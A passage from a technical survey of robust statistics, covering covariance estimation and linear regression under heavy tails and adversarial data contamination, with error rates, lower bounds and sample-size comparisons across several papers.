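A lower cutoff loses more variance but reduces the most that one point can contribute to the sample variance, α²/n. Choosing α² = √(nd) balances the two effects. The share of variance lost is then at most C√(d/n), and no point contributes more than √(d/n). The cutoff removes at most Cd points on average, however large the sample is. With d = 100 and a million normal inputs, it removes at most 300 points on average and loses at most 3% of the variance. The actual loss is practically zero, because the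 cutoff on the squared length is 10,000 and normal inputs have squared lengths close to 100.

Mendelson and Zhivotovskiy (2018), in *Robust covariance estimation under $L_4-L_2$ norm equivalence*, use this cutoff, lowered by a logarithmic factor. (They write C as L⁴, which is misprinted as L² in their bound on E‖x‖⁴.) Oliveira shrinks long points to the cutoff instead of deleting them, and the same bound on the lost variance holds.

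A length cutoff fixes unlucky clean samples, but the filter is still needed because an adversary can place points just inside the cutoff. If these points all lie in one direction, they add εα² = ε√(nd) to the sample variance in that direction. This is 10 when d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, and it grows with the sample size.

### Estimating the covariance matrix itself

Σ can be estimated robustly under the same fourth-moment condition. The error bounds depend on the effective rank r = tr Σ/‖Σ‖, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The effective rank is at most d, and is much smaller if most of the variance lies in a few directions.

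Mendelson and Zhivotovskiy treat heavy-tailed data without contamination. They discard the long points, split the rest into about log(1/τ) blocks and compute the sample covariance of each block. They then look for a matrix that agrees as closely as possible with more than half of the blocks, where the agreeing blocks may differ from one pair of directions to the next. The right cutoff depends on tr Σ and ‖Σ‖, which are unknown, so they first estimate both to within a factor of two from separate parts of the sample. With probability at least 1 − τ, the error in every direction is at most a constant, depending on C, times

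‖Σ‖ · (√(r log r / n) + √(log(1/τ)/n)).

The best earlier bound under this condition multiplied log(1/τ) by r instead of adding it as a separate term. For r = d = 100, a failure probability τ of one in a million, and constants set to 1, the earlier bound requires about 1,840 points and the new one about 470.

Their result also has a sharper confidence term, which replaces ‖Σ‖ with the largest standard deviation of (uᵀx̃)(vᵀx̃) over unit vectors u and v, where x̃ is the input after the cutoff. Suppose the features are independent coin flips, one with values ±10 and the rest with values ±1. Then ‖Σ‖ is 100, but that standard deviation is at most about 14 if we ignore the cutoff, because the square of the large feature is always 100.

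Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy remove the factor log r and allow strong contamination. Their estimator caps squared projections instead of lengths. For each direction v, it averages ⟨v, x⟩² over the sample after replacing every value above a fixed level with that level. It then reports the covariance matrix that comes closest to these averages in the worst direction. A planted point can add at most the level divided by n, whatever its length. For inputs with bounded fourth moments, the error is at most of order

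‖Σ‖ · (√((r + log(1/τ))/n) + √ε),

and they prove that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The capping level depends on both ε and τ, so the user has to choose them beforehand.

Neither paper gives a fast algorithm, since both estimators involve conditions on every direction at once. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy do not address computation, but they cite evidence that heavy-tailed covariance estimation by medians of block averages is computationally hard. They also prove that, with more than four bounded moments, the sample covariance of the points kept after a length cutoff has an error of order √(r/n), but the constant in their proof grows without limit as the number of moments approaches four. Whether the bound holds at exactly four is a well-known open problem, even for identity covariance. Capping the projections instead of using a length cutoff avoids this problem.

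All of these errors are measured relative to ‖Σ‖, the largest variance in any direction, so an estimate with a small error can still be useless for a rare feature of small variance. Oliveira's lower bound does not have this limitation, because it holds relative to the variance in each direction.

### The price of a small failure probability

Theorems about random samples allow a failure probability τ, and methods differ greatly in how their error grows as τ shrinks. For least squares on clean data, the mean squared error is about σ²d/n, so Markov's inequality bounds the error by about σ√(d/(nτ)) with probability 1 − τ.

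Pensia and colleagues show that least squares can be this bad. In their example, the entries of each input are independent fair coin flips with values ±1, so C is below 3. The noise is +σ√(n/(2τ)) or −σ√(n/(2τ)), each with probability τ/n, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is σ². With probability at least τ, exactly one of the n records has nonzero noise. When this happens, the error of least squares is close to the length of that record's eᵢxᵢ/n, which is σ√(d/(2nτ)), because Σ̂ is close to the identity.

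Other estimators achieve an error of order σ(√(d/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n)). The table compares the two expressions for d = 10 and n = 1,000, taking the constants in the second expression to be 1.

| Failure probability τ | Least squares in the example | Estimators with logarithmic dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22σ | 0.15σ |
| 1% | 0.71σ | 0.17σ |
| 0.01% | 7.1σ | 0.20σ |
| 0.0001% | 71σ | 0.22σ |

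The median of block averages shows where the logarithm comes from. If n numbers of variance σ² are split into k blocks, each block average misses the mean by more than 2σ√(k/n) with probability at most 1/4, by Chebyshev's inequality. The median of the averages misses by that much only if at least half of the blocks do, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). So k = 8 log(1/τ) blocks give an error of order σ√(log(1/τ)/n) with probability at least 1 − τ. One enormous value affects only one block's average and leaves the median almost unchanged.

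Least squares has difficulty in this example because of the noise, whose kurtosis is n/(2τ), or 50,000 for n = 1,000 and τ = 1%. A bound on the fourth moments of the inputs cannot exclude such noise, but a bound on higher moments of the noise can. Oliveira's theorem for least squares assumes that the product of noise and input has bounded moments of order 2q for some q ≥ 2. Its error bound then depends on τ only through log(1/τ), as long as n is at least of order d + τ^(−2/q). Least squares therefore does well on such data unless the sample is small and the required failure probability τ is very low. With q = 2, for example, a failure probability of one in a million requires at least a million records, up to a constant.

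### Filtering the inputs before Huber regression

Pensia and colleagues use the difference between the lower and upper sides to rescue classical regression methods. Their algorithm has three steps.

1. Split the records into pairs, subtract one record of each pair from the other and divide by √2. The differences follow the same linear model, and their noise is symmetric around zero.
2. Run the filter on the inputs of these differences, ignoring the responses, until the second moments are close to those of the identity matrix.
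3. Run Huber regression on the records that remain.

Pairing halves the number of records and can double the contaminated fraction. It also brings the inputs closer to normal, because if two independent inputs have kurtosis C in some direction, their difference has kurtosis (C + 3)/2 in that direction.

The proof requires that, after filtering, every subset containing nearly all of the remaining points has a second moment between constants L and U in every direction. Pensia and colleagues call this weak stability. Heavy-tailed clean inputs satisfy the lower bound L with high probability without filtering, but they can violate the upper bound U, which the filter enforces. Planted inputs can also raise the second moment, as in the five-point example, where the planted input of 10 raised the average of x² from 2 to 22.

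The upper bound limits the length of the gradient of the Huber loss at the true weights. That gradient is minus the average of ψ(eᵢ)xᵢ, where ψ caps the noise eᵢ at γ in absolute value. The capped noise is symmetric and bounded, so the gradient's length is at most of order γ√U · (√(d/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n)), even if the noise has infinite variance.

Because of the lower bound, the loss curves upwards around the true weights w*. Only records with a residual below γ contribute curvature. At a distance r from w*, at most a share 2r√U/γ of the records have predictions that differ from the true ones by more than γ/2, and few records have noise above γ/2. The remaining records have residuals of at most γ and form a large subset, so their second moments are at least L. If a convex function has a small gradient at w* and curvature of at least L around it, the distance from w* to its minimum is at most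 the gradient's length divided by L.

Without contamination, and for inputs with identity covariance and bounded fourth moments, the resulting theorem gives an error of order

γ(√(d/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n)), for n at least of order d log d.

The user has to choose γ large enough that the difference between two noise values rarely exceeds it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a constant multiple of σ is enough. Pensia and colleagues suggest estimating the scale from the residuals of a least absolute deviations fit on filtered data. Least absolute deviations has no threshold to tune.

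Under strong contamination, √(d/n) becomes √(d log d/n), and the bound gains a term of order γε^(3/4) that does not shrink with more data. If the covariance matrix is unknown, with eigenvalues between 1/2 and 2, that term is of order γ√ε. The filter must now allow for a fraction of about ε + log(1/τ)/n bad points. The log(1/τ)/n term covers clean points that happen to be extreme, which the proof treats in the same way as corrupted points. The user needs to know only an upper bound on ε.

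The extra term disappears if the adversary replaces inputs before the responses are generated. Then y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + e still holds for the replaced inputs, with the same independent noise, so the filter only has to keep the inputs balanced.

The paper's simulations use 40 features, 200 records and a true weight vector of length 1, with 50,000 repetitions. In the uncontaminated test, the densities of the features and the noise fall off like |x|⁻³, so their variances are infinite and the theorem does not apply. Removing 10 of the 200 records still made Huber regression clearly more accurate, especially in the worst repetitions. It also helped least trimmed squares, which fits only the records with the smallest residuals. The largest error of ordinary least squares was about 37.

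In the contaminated test, the experimenters set the responses of 20 records to 200 and, in 10 of these, also replaced the input with a vector whose entries were all 10. The filter removed 30 points. Filtering again greatly reduced the errors of both methods, which without it were up to 16 for least trimmed squares and between 18 and 150 for ordinary least squares. However, a simple cutoff on length would also have removed the planted inputs, since their length was 63 and that of a clean input was typically about 4. Huber regression could handle the other ten corrupted records, whose inputs were genuine.

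### How many points the theorems ask for

The table lists the minimum sample size for each guarantee. It omits the terms that depend on τ, takes d as the effective rank and sets constants to 1 in the last column.

| Work | Guarantee | Sample of order | d = 100, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sever* | regression, strong contamination | d⁵/ε² | 10¹⁴ |
| Pensia and colleagues | regression, strong contamination | d log d | 460 |
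| Mendelson and Zhivotovskiy | covariance, heavy tails | d log d | 460 |
| Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy | covariance, strong contamination | d | 100 |
| Oliveira | lower bound on the sample variance, clean data | d | 100 |

Much of the gap between the two regression results comes from what each method filters. Sever filters gradients and requires a bound on their variance at every w. If w* − w points along some input x, that input alone contributes about ‖x‖⁴/n to the variance, relative to ‖w* − w‖². Even for normal inputs, ‖x‖⁴ is close to d², so n has to be at least of order d². With only four bounded moments, ‖x‖⁴ may still be of order d²/ε after the εn longest points are deleted, which raises the requirement to d²/ε. The other method filters using the second moments of the inputs, which do not depend on w and to which each point contributes only ‖x‖²/n.

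Sever's theorem also covers more covariance matrices than the theorems of Pensia and colleagues, which require the covariance to be the identity or close to it. Learning without that assumption may require more data. Pensia and colleagues cite a lower bound for algorithms that use the data only through averages of chosen functions, a class that includes most known methods. If the covariance is unknown, such algorithms need about d² points to bring the error below order √ε, even for normal inputs.

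For heavy-tailed regression without contamination, Pensia and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones. An estimator by Lugosi and Mendelson needs only on the order of d points, but its running time is exponential in d. Cherapanamjeri, Hopkins and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method that needs about d√log(1/τ) points. It requires inputs with certifiable moment bounds, and it is impractical because it solves a large semidefinite program.

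### When the inputs are past states

All of these results assume that the clean records are independent. In a linear dynamical system, they are not. The state of the system at time t is a list x_t of d numbers, and the next state is

x_(t+1) = Ax_t + η_(t+1),

where A is an unknown matrix and η is fresh noise. Estimating A is a linear regression in which the inputs are past states. Each state is the response at one step and the input at the next, so one corrupted state spoils two records.

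In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) prove an error bound for learning A from a single contaminated trajectory of T states, under four main assumptions. To their knowledge, it is the first such bound for adversarial contamination.

- The noise is normal with identity covariance.
- The system is stable, in the sense that the norms of the powers of A have a finite sum.
- Only k entries of A are nonzero, and the learner knows the sum of their absolute values.
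- The adversary chooses which s states to corrupt without looking at the data. The corrupted values are arbitrary and may depend on the clean states.

The last assumption makes the adversary weaker than under strong contamination, because it cannot pick out the most informative states.

The fourth-moment condition holds here. Each state is a sum of past normal noise vectors, each multiplied by a power of A, so it is normal and C = 3. If the noise were heavy-tailed with constant C, the states would have a constant of at most max(C, 3), because linear maps and sums of independent parts preserve the bound. But Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi say that iterative filtering, as Pensia and colleagues use it, does not carry over directly, because the proofs that averages concentrate fail when the records depend on each other.

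They therefore use a much simpler filter, which drops a pair of consecutive states if any entry exceeds a fixed cutoff. On the remaining pairs, they fit A together with a separate correction vector for each time step, with a penalty that keeps most of the corrections at zero. Up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on stability, the sum of the squared errors in the entries of A is at most of order

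k/T + ds/T.

If a fixed share ε of the states is corrupt, the second term is dε and does not shrink as the trajectory gets longer. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi consider the bound close to optimal for estimating A and the corrections together. For A alone, they expect s²/T² to replace s/T.

As printed, the theorem also requires the trajectory length T to be at least of order k²s when s is large, up to logarithms and the stability factor. This limits the corrupted share to about 1/k². (A later remark in the paper omits the factor s.) The paper attributes the dependence on k² to its proof technique.

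Their experiments use systems with 50 features and k = 150, so k² is 22,500, but the trajectories have at most 800 states, which is too short for the theorem to apply. They added large Cauchy-distributed errors to up to 10% of the states and compared the penalized method with several versions of least trimmed squares. All but one of the robust methods became more accurate as the trajectory grew, while ordinary least squares did not. At 10% contamination, the best method was a version of least trimmed squares that selects which states to keep and which consecutive pairs to use, and the error bound does not cover it.

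## How the error depends on the contaminated fraction

Some of the error bounds so far are of order √ε and others of order ε^(3/4). The exponent depends on how many moments are bounded and on whether the noise is independent of the inputs. For inputs and noise with k bounded moments, where k is even and at least 4, Bakshi and Prasad prove that the prediction-norm error is of order ε^(1−2/k) · σ if the noise may depend on the inputs, and ε^(1−1/k) · σ if it is independent of them. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Normal inputs have bounded moments of every order, and for them the error is almost proportional to ε.

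The table gives the error as a multiple of σ, with unlimited data and constants set to 1.

| Inputs and noise | Order of the error | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 moments, noise may depend on x | ε^(1/2) | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 8 moments, noise may depend on x | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| 4 moments, independent noise | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| 8 moments, independent noise | ε^(7/8) | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
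| Normal inputs and noise, polynomial time | ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 | 0.0009 |
| Normal inputs with known covariance, filter and Huber regression | ε √log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.0003 |
| Normal inputs and noise, unlimited computation | ε | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

Bakshi and Prasad's own table lists the excess squared loss, so its exponents are twice as large.

A rate that is better for very small ε can be worse at realistic contamination levels. At 1% contamination, ε log(1/ε) is larger than ε^(3/4), and it is smaller only below about 0.02%. The constants also grow with k, the number of bounded moments. For normal inputs and independent normal noise, the moments contribute a factor of 1.73 at k = 4 and 3.20 at k = 8. At 1% contamination, these factors raise ε^(3/4) from 0.032 to 0.055 and ε^(7/8) from 0.018 to 0.057, so using eight moments instead of four gains nothing.

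### Why independent noise helps

The proof that nearby distributions have nearby solutions reduces to bounding E[rz; A]. Here r is the residual, z is the difference between the two solutions' predictions, and A is an event of probability ε. By Hölder's inequality, for any m > 1,

|E[rz; A]| ≤ ε^(1−1/m) · (E|rz|^m)^(1/m).

The exponent therefore depends on how many moments the product rz has. If r and z are dependent, they can be large on the same records, and k moments of each guarantee only k/2 moments of the product. Setting m = k/2 gives the earlier rate ε^(1−2/k). If r and z are independent, E|rz|^k equals E|r|^k · E|z|^k, so the product has k moments and the rate is ε^(1−1/k). Eight moments with dependent noise therefore give the same rate, ε^(3/4), as four with independent noise.

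For normal inputs and normal noise at 1% contamination, the earlier bound on the error was 0.65σ. With independence and four moments, the same calculation gives 0.24σ.

The argument needs independence under both distributions, and the learner chooses one of them. It must therefore restrict its search to candidates with this property. Independence is hard to enforce in an algorithm, so Bakshi and Prasad replace it with a condition they call **negatively correlated moments**. If r is the residual of the best linear predictor, there must be a fixed number A such that

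E[⟨v, x⟩^m r^m] ≤ A · E⟨v, x⟩^m · E r^m

for every direction v and every even m up to k. (Their definition also lists odd m, but their algorithm uses only even powers.) Independent noise satisfies this with A = 1. The name is a little misleading, because A can be larger than 1 and the condition then tolerates some positive correlation. If the standard deviation of the noise varies with x by at most a factor of 2, for example, A = 16 is enough for k = 4.

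Suppose there is a single input x, and the noise is |x| times an independent normal variable. If x is normal, the ratio of the two sides at m = 4 is 105/9, or about 12, so the condition holds. If x follows Student's t with five degrees of freedom, the condition fails because the left side contains the eighth moment of x, which is infinite.

### Dependent noise: a matching lower bound

Bakshi and Prasad also construct two distributions which show that ε^(1−2/k) is the best possible rate for dependent noise. The version below, for k = 4, adds independent standard normal noise u to both. Without u, the residuals are all zero in one distribution and have kurtosis of order 1/ε in the other, which violates the theorem's assumption about the noise.

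The input x is ε^(−1/4) or −ε^(−1/4) with total probability ε, and otherwise uniform on [−1, 1]. In the first world, y = x + u in every record. In the second, y = u when the input is large and y = x + u otherwise. The worlds differ only in a fraction ε of the records, so an adversary can make them look the same.

- The inputs have variance √ε + (1 − ε)/3 and fourth moment 1 + (1 − ε)/5, so C is below 10.8 for every ε.
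- In the first world the best slope is 1.
- In the second world E[xy] = (1 − ε)/3, because only the uniform part contributes. The best slope is therefore (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + 3√ε). The printed proof has E[xy] = 1 − ε, without the factor 1/3, which changes the slope but not the order of the result.
- The predictions of the two slopes differ by √ε / √(√ε + (1 − ε)/3) in root mean square.

At ε = 1% the slopes are 1 and 0.77, and the predictions differ by 0.15. At ε = 0.01% the slopes are 1 and 0.97, and the predictions differ by 0.017. In one of the two worlds, any learner's error is at least half the difference between the predictions. For every ε, the residuals have a variance between 1 and 4/3 and a kurtosis of at most 4. The error therefore falls only like √ε even though neither the inputs nor the noise get worse as ε shrinks.

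The second world violates the condition of negatively correlated moments because its largest residuals occur at the largest inputs. For m = 4, the ratio of the condition's two sides is about 16 when ε = 1% and about 2,000 when ε = 0.01%. For general k, large inputs of size ε^(−1/k) give a difference of order ε^(1−2/k).

### Independent noise: the published lower bound does not fix C

Bakshi and Prasad call the rate ε^(1−1/k) optimal for independent noise as well, and Pensia and colleagues cite this lower bound when they call their own rate near-optimal. But in the published example, the fourth-moment constant C grows as ε shrinks. For k = 4, the example's second input is ±ε^(−1/4) with total probability ε and otherwise almost zero. Its variance is about √ε and its fourth moment is about 1, so C is about 1/ε, which is 100 at 1% contamination and 10,000 at 0.01%. This is again the case of a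 rare feature, where no learner can succeed, whatever the noise. The example therefore does not settle the best rate for a fixed C.

A second lower bound does have a fixed constant. *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues, 2020) proves that the error is at least of order √ε · σ even when the noise is independent of the inputs. In the proof, the input always equals 1, so estimating the weight amounts to estimating a mean, and the two distributions are essentially the pair that gave the √ε limit for means earlier.

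The bound does not apply when the inputs have mean zero. Pensia and colleagues reach an error of ε^(3/4) · σ when the inputs have four bounded moments and a known covariance matrix, and the noise is independent with finite variance. Their method first subtracts records in pairs, which would remove a constant input.

For mean-zero inputs with a fixed C, the contaminated data determine the predictions with an error smaller than ε^(1−1/k). Suppose two linear models with independent noise of variance at most σ² are within total variation distance ε, and let s be the root mean squared difference between their predictions.

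1. The input distributions of the two models are within ε of each other. Giving the second model the inputs of the first therefore changes it by at most ε, and the models are then within 2ε.
2. With the same inputs in both, this distance is an average over x. For a typical x, the first model's noise, shifted by the difference in predictions at x, must have nearly the same distribution as the second model's noise.
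3. Apply this to two independent inputs x and x̃. The first model's noise must look nearly the same after a shift by h, the difference between the shifts at x and at x̃. Averaged over both inputs, the total variation distance is at most 4ε.
4. Shifting noise of variance σ² by h changes its distribution by at least the smaller of 1/2 and |h|/(16σ). Otherwise a few such shifts could move the noise by 4σ without much change, which Chebyshev's inequality rules out.
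5. Since C is bounded, |h| exceeds s with probability at least 1/(2(C + 3)).

Together these steps give s ≤ 128(C + 3) · εσ when ε is below 1/(16(C + 3)). The constant is far too large for the bound to be useful when 1% of the data is contaminated, and the argument does not provide an algorithm. But it shows that ε^(1−1/k) is not a lower bound on the error's order when the noise is independent and C is fixed.

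The exponent 1 − 1/k is the right one for the weaker condition of negatively correlated moments. Let x be a fair ±1 coin, so that C = 1, and let y be standard normal noise. Replacing y by ε^(−1/4) · x in a randomly chosen fraction ε of the records changes the best slope from 0 to ε^(3/4), or 0.032 at 1% contamination. The kurtosis of the residuals stays bounded, and because x² is always 1, the condition holds for even powers with A = 1. The error therefore scales as ε^(3/4) rather than ε when a condition on moments replaces independence.

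### Normal inputs

Gao (2017) proves in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth* that, for normal inputs and noise under Huber contamination, an error of order ε · σ is achievable for any covariance matrix, and that no method can do better. His estimator chooses the weight vector w with the largest regression depth. To compute the depth of w, take for each direction v the share of records for which ⟨v, x⟩ and the residual y − ⟨w, x⟩ do not have opposite signs. The depth is the smallest of these shares. At the true weights, the share is one half in every direction. Because only signs count, a planted record cannot change any share by more than 1/n, however extreme its values.

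If w has prediction-norm error s, its depth is about s/(πσ) below one half. With unlimited data and 1% contamination, the deepest w therefore has error at most about 0.032σ. No method can guarantee less than about 0.016σ, because two normal models whose predictions differ by πεσ are only about ε apart in total variation. But finding the deepest w takes time exponential in d.

Faster methods have an error larger by a logarithmic factor. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart reached ε log(1/ε) in 2018. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues obtain the same rate for sub-Gaussian inputs with identity covariance, and Pensia and colleagues improve it to ε √log(1/ε). Both factors come from the tails of the gradient. The product of two independent normal variables exceeds t with probability roughly e^(−t), so the largest fraction ε of these products has size log(1/ε). The Huber loss caps the noise, so the product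 of the noise and a normal input has normal tails, and the largest fraction ε of these products has size √log(1/ε).

### Certifiable moment bounds

The general rates apply to a learner that can search over all nearby distributions. Klivans and colleagues, and Bakshi and Prasad, assume more than bounded moments to make this search feasible.

The difference between the two sides of the fourth-moment condition,

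C(E⟨v, x⟩²)² − E⟨v, x⟩⁴,

is a polynomial of degree four in the entries of v. The condition requires this polynomial never to be negative, and in general that is hard to check. If the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, it obviously cannot be negative, and a computer can find the squares by semidefinite programming, a well-understood type of convex optimization. A moment bound with a proof of this kind is called certifiable.

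For independent ±1 coins, E⟨v, x⟩⁴ = 3(Σvᵢ²)² − 2Σvᵢ⁴. With C = 3, the difference C(E⟨v, x⟩²)² − E⟨v, x⟩⁴ is 2Σ(vᵢ²)², which is a sum of squares. For normal inputs with the same C, the difference is zero. Independent features with bounded kurtosis also have certifiable fourth moments, and linear maps preserve certifiability.

Klivans and colleagues use certifiability as follows.

1. They introduce unknowns for a corrected data set of n records, for a weight vector w, and for n switches aᵢ.
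2. The equations aᵢ² = aᵢ force each switch to be 0 or 1, and a fraction 1 − ε of the switches must be 1. Where aᵢ = 1, the corrected record must equal the observed one.
3. Subject to these equations, they minimize the mean squared residual of w on the corrected data.

Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard. The sum-of-squares method relaxes it by replacing a distribution over solutions with a pseudo-distribution, a list of values for the averages of all low-degree products of the unknowns. These values must be consistent with the equations, and the average of any square must be nonnegative, but they need not be the averages of any real distribution. A semidefinite program can find them. The final estimate is the pseudo-distribution's average of w.

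Any inequality that follows from the equations by a short sum-of-squares proof also holds for the pseudo-distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz and Hölder inequalities have such proofs. The proof that w is close to the truth also applies the fourth-moment bound in the direction of the error in w, which is an unknown of the program. It therefore requires an algebraic derivation of the bound that treats the direction v as a symbol, because knowing that the bound is true for every real v is not enough.

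Bakshi and Prasad obtain better rates by adding constraints to the program. The corrected inputs and residuals must have bounded moments, the gradient at w must vanish, and the moments must be negatively correlated. The last condition needs no certificate because they impose it directly on the corrected data. The sample size is of order (d log d)^O(k) and the running time is n^O(k). For normal inputs they choose k = log(1/ε), which gives an error of order ε log(1/ε), but the running time is then not polynomial in d and 1/ε.

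According to *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024), Hopkins and Li showed in 2019 that some distributions with bounded moments have no sum-of-squares certificate, even of very high degree, under standard assumptions of complexity theory. This limits the sum-of-squares method, but some other fast methods don't need certificates. Gradient filters reach an error of order √ε for well-conditioned inputs, and filtering the inputs reaches ε^(1−1/k) when the covariance is known.

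In 2024 Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel proved that all sub-Gaussian distributions have certifiable moments. Earlier results covered narrower classes, such as linear maps of independent features and distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a smooth function of the inputs can vary. Certifiability is therefore no longer an extra assumption for sub-Gaussian inputs, but it still is for heavier-tailed inputs with dependent features.

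### The cost of not knowing the covariance matrix

With normal inputs and a known covariance matrix, about d/ε² records are enough for an error of order ε log(1/ε). If the covariance matrix Σ is unknown, a learner can first estimate it robustly and then rescale the inputs, but this takes about d²/ε² records, which is 10,000 times as many when d = 10,000 features.

The lower bound of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, mentioned earlier, is evidence that fast algorithms need about d² records to bring the error below order √ε. It applies to statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages of chosen functions of the data. In their construction, the true weights point along a hidden direction v and have a length of order √ε. For each value of y, the clean inputs have a mean of order √ε · y along v, and the adversary plants records that cancel this mean. It controls only a fraction ε of the records,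 so the planted inputs must lie at a distance of order y/√ε, and they add a constant amount to the variance along v. The clean inputs have a correspondingly smaller variance along v, so the total variance is the same in every direction. A learner that knew Σ could detect the attack, because Σ has this smaller variance along v.

The planted records also match the third moment, so the data differ from pure noise only in their fourth and higher moments along v. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d. A test aimed at the wrong direction detects the signal only through the fourth power of this number, 1/d², so an algorithm needs either about d² records or an enormous number of queries.

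*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to covariance matrices with any condition number κ. When the noise level σ is also unknown and εκ is below a constant, fast statistical-query algorithms with fewer than about d² records cannot bring the error below order √(εκ) · σ.

Both results concern large d at a fixed level of contamination. Adil and colleagues' exact bound is d² divided by √κ and by e^O(1/ε). With the unstated constant set to 1, e^O(1/ε) is about 10⁴³ at ε = 1%, so the theorem gives no useful bound for any realistic number of features. The d² requirement also seems to weaken as ε shrinks. Adil and colleagues point to a 2025 algorithm that estimates the covariance matrix from about ε²d² + d records, ignoring small extra powers of d. For 10,000 features and 1% contamination, ε²d² is 10,000, while d² is 100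 million.

### Condition numbers in the faster methods

The guarantees of faster methods depend on κ, unlike those of sum-of-squares methods. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use robust gradient descent. Like earlier robust gradient methods, theirs needs ε to be below order 1/κ². It uses about d/ε records, and its running time is nearly linear in the size of the data but has a factor of 1/ε⁶. That factor is a trillion at 1% contamination, though they say newer solvers could make it logarithmic.

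Jambulapati, Li, Schramm and Tian weakened this requirement in 2021 by measuring progress in the prediction norm instead of the distance to the true weights. Let L and μ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ, and let s be the current prediction-norm error. The fourth-moment condition limits the part of the gradient's standard deviation that depends on s to at most √(CL) · s in every direction. A robust estimate of the gradient is therefore off by about √(εCL) · s. Converting this error to the prediction norm multiplies it by at most 1/√μ, which gives a bound of about √(Cεκ) · s. This bound is smaller than s if ε is below 1/(Cκ). The noise contributes a final error of order √(εκ) · σ.

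The earlier proof requires about d² records. Adil and colleagues analyse the same algorithm for normal inputs and reduce the dependence on d to d log d. The proof has to bound, for every direction v, how much the error direction u can inflate the average of ⟨x, u⟩²⟨x, v⟩² over the clean records. The earlier proof bounds the probability of failure for one u by about e^(−n/d), where n is the number of records, so covering all directions requires n of order d². Adil and colleagues split v into a part along u and a part whose projection is independent of ⟨x, u⟩, which lowers the probability of failure to about e^(−n), up to logarithmic factors. This split works because uncorrelated projections of a normal distribution are independent, which bounded fourth moments alone do not guarantee.

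The table uses Adil and colleagues' comparison for normal inputs and omits logarithms. The last column sets constants to 1.

| Method | Records | Largest ε, in order | Error divided by σ | At ε = 0.1%, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | d/ε | 1/κ² | κ√ε | 0.32 |
| Jambulapati and colleagues | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | 1/κ | √(εκ) | 0.10 |
| Adil and colleagues | d/ε⁴ | 1/κ | √(εκ) | 0.10 |
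| Bakshi and Prasad | d²/ε² | a constant | ε^(3/4) | 0.006 |

The improvement from d² to d comes with an increase from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴. With constants set to 1, d/ε⁴ is less than d²/ε² only if d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 at 1% contamination and a million at 0.1%. Bakshi and Prasad's method has the smallest error in the table, but its semidefinite program is far slower to solve.

Some restriction on εκ may be unavoidable for fast methods with few records. Adil and colleagues construct an example in which the clean inputs have variance 1/κ along a hidden direction, and normally distributed planted records hide both this small variance and the relation between x and y. A planted distribution with the required covariance exists only if εκ ≥ 1 − ε. Above this threshold, low-degree polynomial tests, a class that includes many spectral methods, need about the smaller of dε²κ² and ε²d² records to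 distinguish the example from data in which y is independent of x. With a million features, κ = 1,000 and ε = 1%, both quantities are 100 million, or 100 records per feature. With fewer records, a fast method might do no better, up to a constant factor, than always predicting zero. Adil and colleagues do not know of a fast algorithm that matches this bound when κ is below √d.

These are all prediction errors. For the weights themselves, no method can avoid an error that depends on κ, because in a direction where the inputs have variance 1/κ, a prediction error of s corresponds to a weight error of √κ · s.

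### Sparse regression

In many problems, only m of the d weights are nonzero. About m log d records are then enough if the inputs are well-conditioned and the data are uncontaminated, but a fast method needs more records when there is contamination. Liu and Novikov give two polynomial-time guarantees for an unknown covariance matrix with a bounded condition number.

- If the third moments are bounded in every direction and the fourth moment of each feature is bounded, m² log d/ε records are enough for an error of order √ε · σ.
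- If the fourth moments are certifiable and the eighth moment of each feature is bounded, m⁴ log d/ε³ records are enough for an error of order ε^(3/4) · σ.

The first guarantee does not need a bounded fourth moment in every direction. Liu and Novikov add that any moment above the second can replace the third, though this makes the constant larger. The best earlier method, by Sasai in 2022, required fourth moments in every direction and eighth moments of each feature, and its sample size grew with the size of the true weights. The noise need only be independent of the inputs and have at least 1% of its values no larger than σ, which is a scale here, not a standard deviation, so even Cauchy noise, which has no mean, is allowed.

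The method filters the inputs with a sum-of-squares relaxation, then fits a weighted Huber regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The second guarantee was the first for a polynomial-time method with error below √ε in sparse regression with unknown covariance. No earlier guarantee of this kind existed even for normal inputs. If the inputs have certifiable moments of a higher even order k and each feature has bounded moments of order 2k, the error improves to ε^(1−1/k) and the sample size grows to m^k log d/ε^(k−1).

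Liu and Novikov's lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms suggest that the powers of m are close to the best possible. Even for normal inputs with identity covariance, such algorithms need about m² records to reach any small constant error. With unknown covariance, they need about m⁴ to get below order √ε. The first bound holds only if ε is at least of order 1/√log d, and the second only if ε is at least of order 1/log d, so they too apply to a fixed contamination level and a very large number of features.

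The smaller error is rarely practical to achieve because it requires so many records. With a million features, of which 20 matter, 1% contamination, and constants set to 1, the first guarantee requires about 550,000 records for an error of 0.1σ. The second reduces the error to 0.03σ but requires about 2 trillion records, four million times as many.

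## Heavy tails, rare features and product features: where the guarantees stop

The error rates so far assume that the fourth-moment constant C is fixed and moderate. If the inputs are heavy-tailed, C can be infinite and the proofs no longer apply, although accurate estimation may still be possible. A rare feature is a more serious problem, because no estimator can succeed once the adversary corrupts enough of the records where the feature is active.

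### Heavy tails

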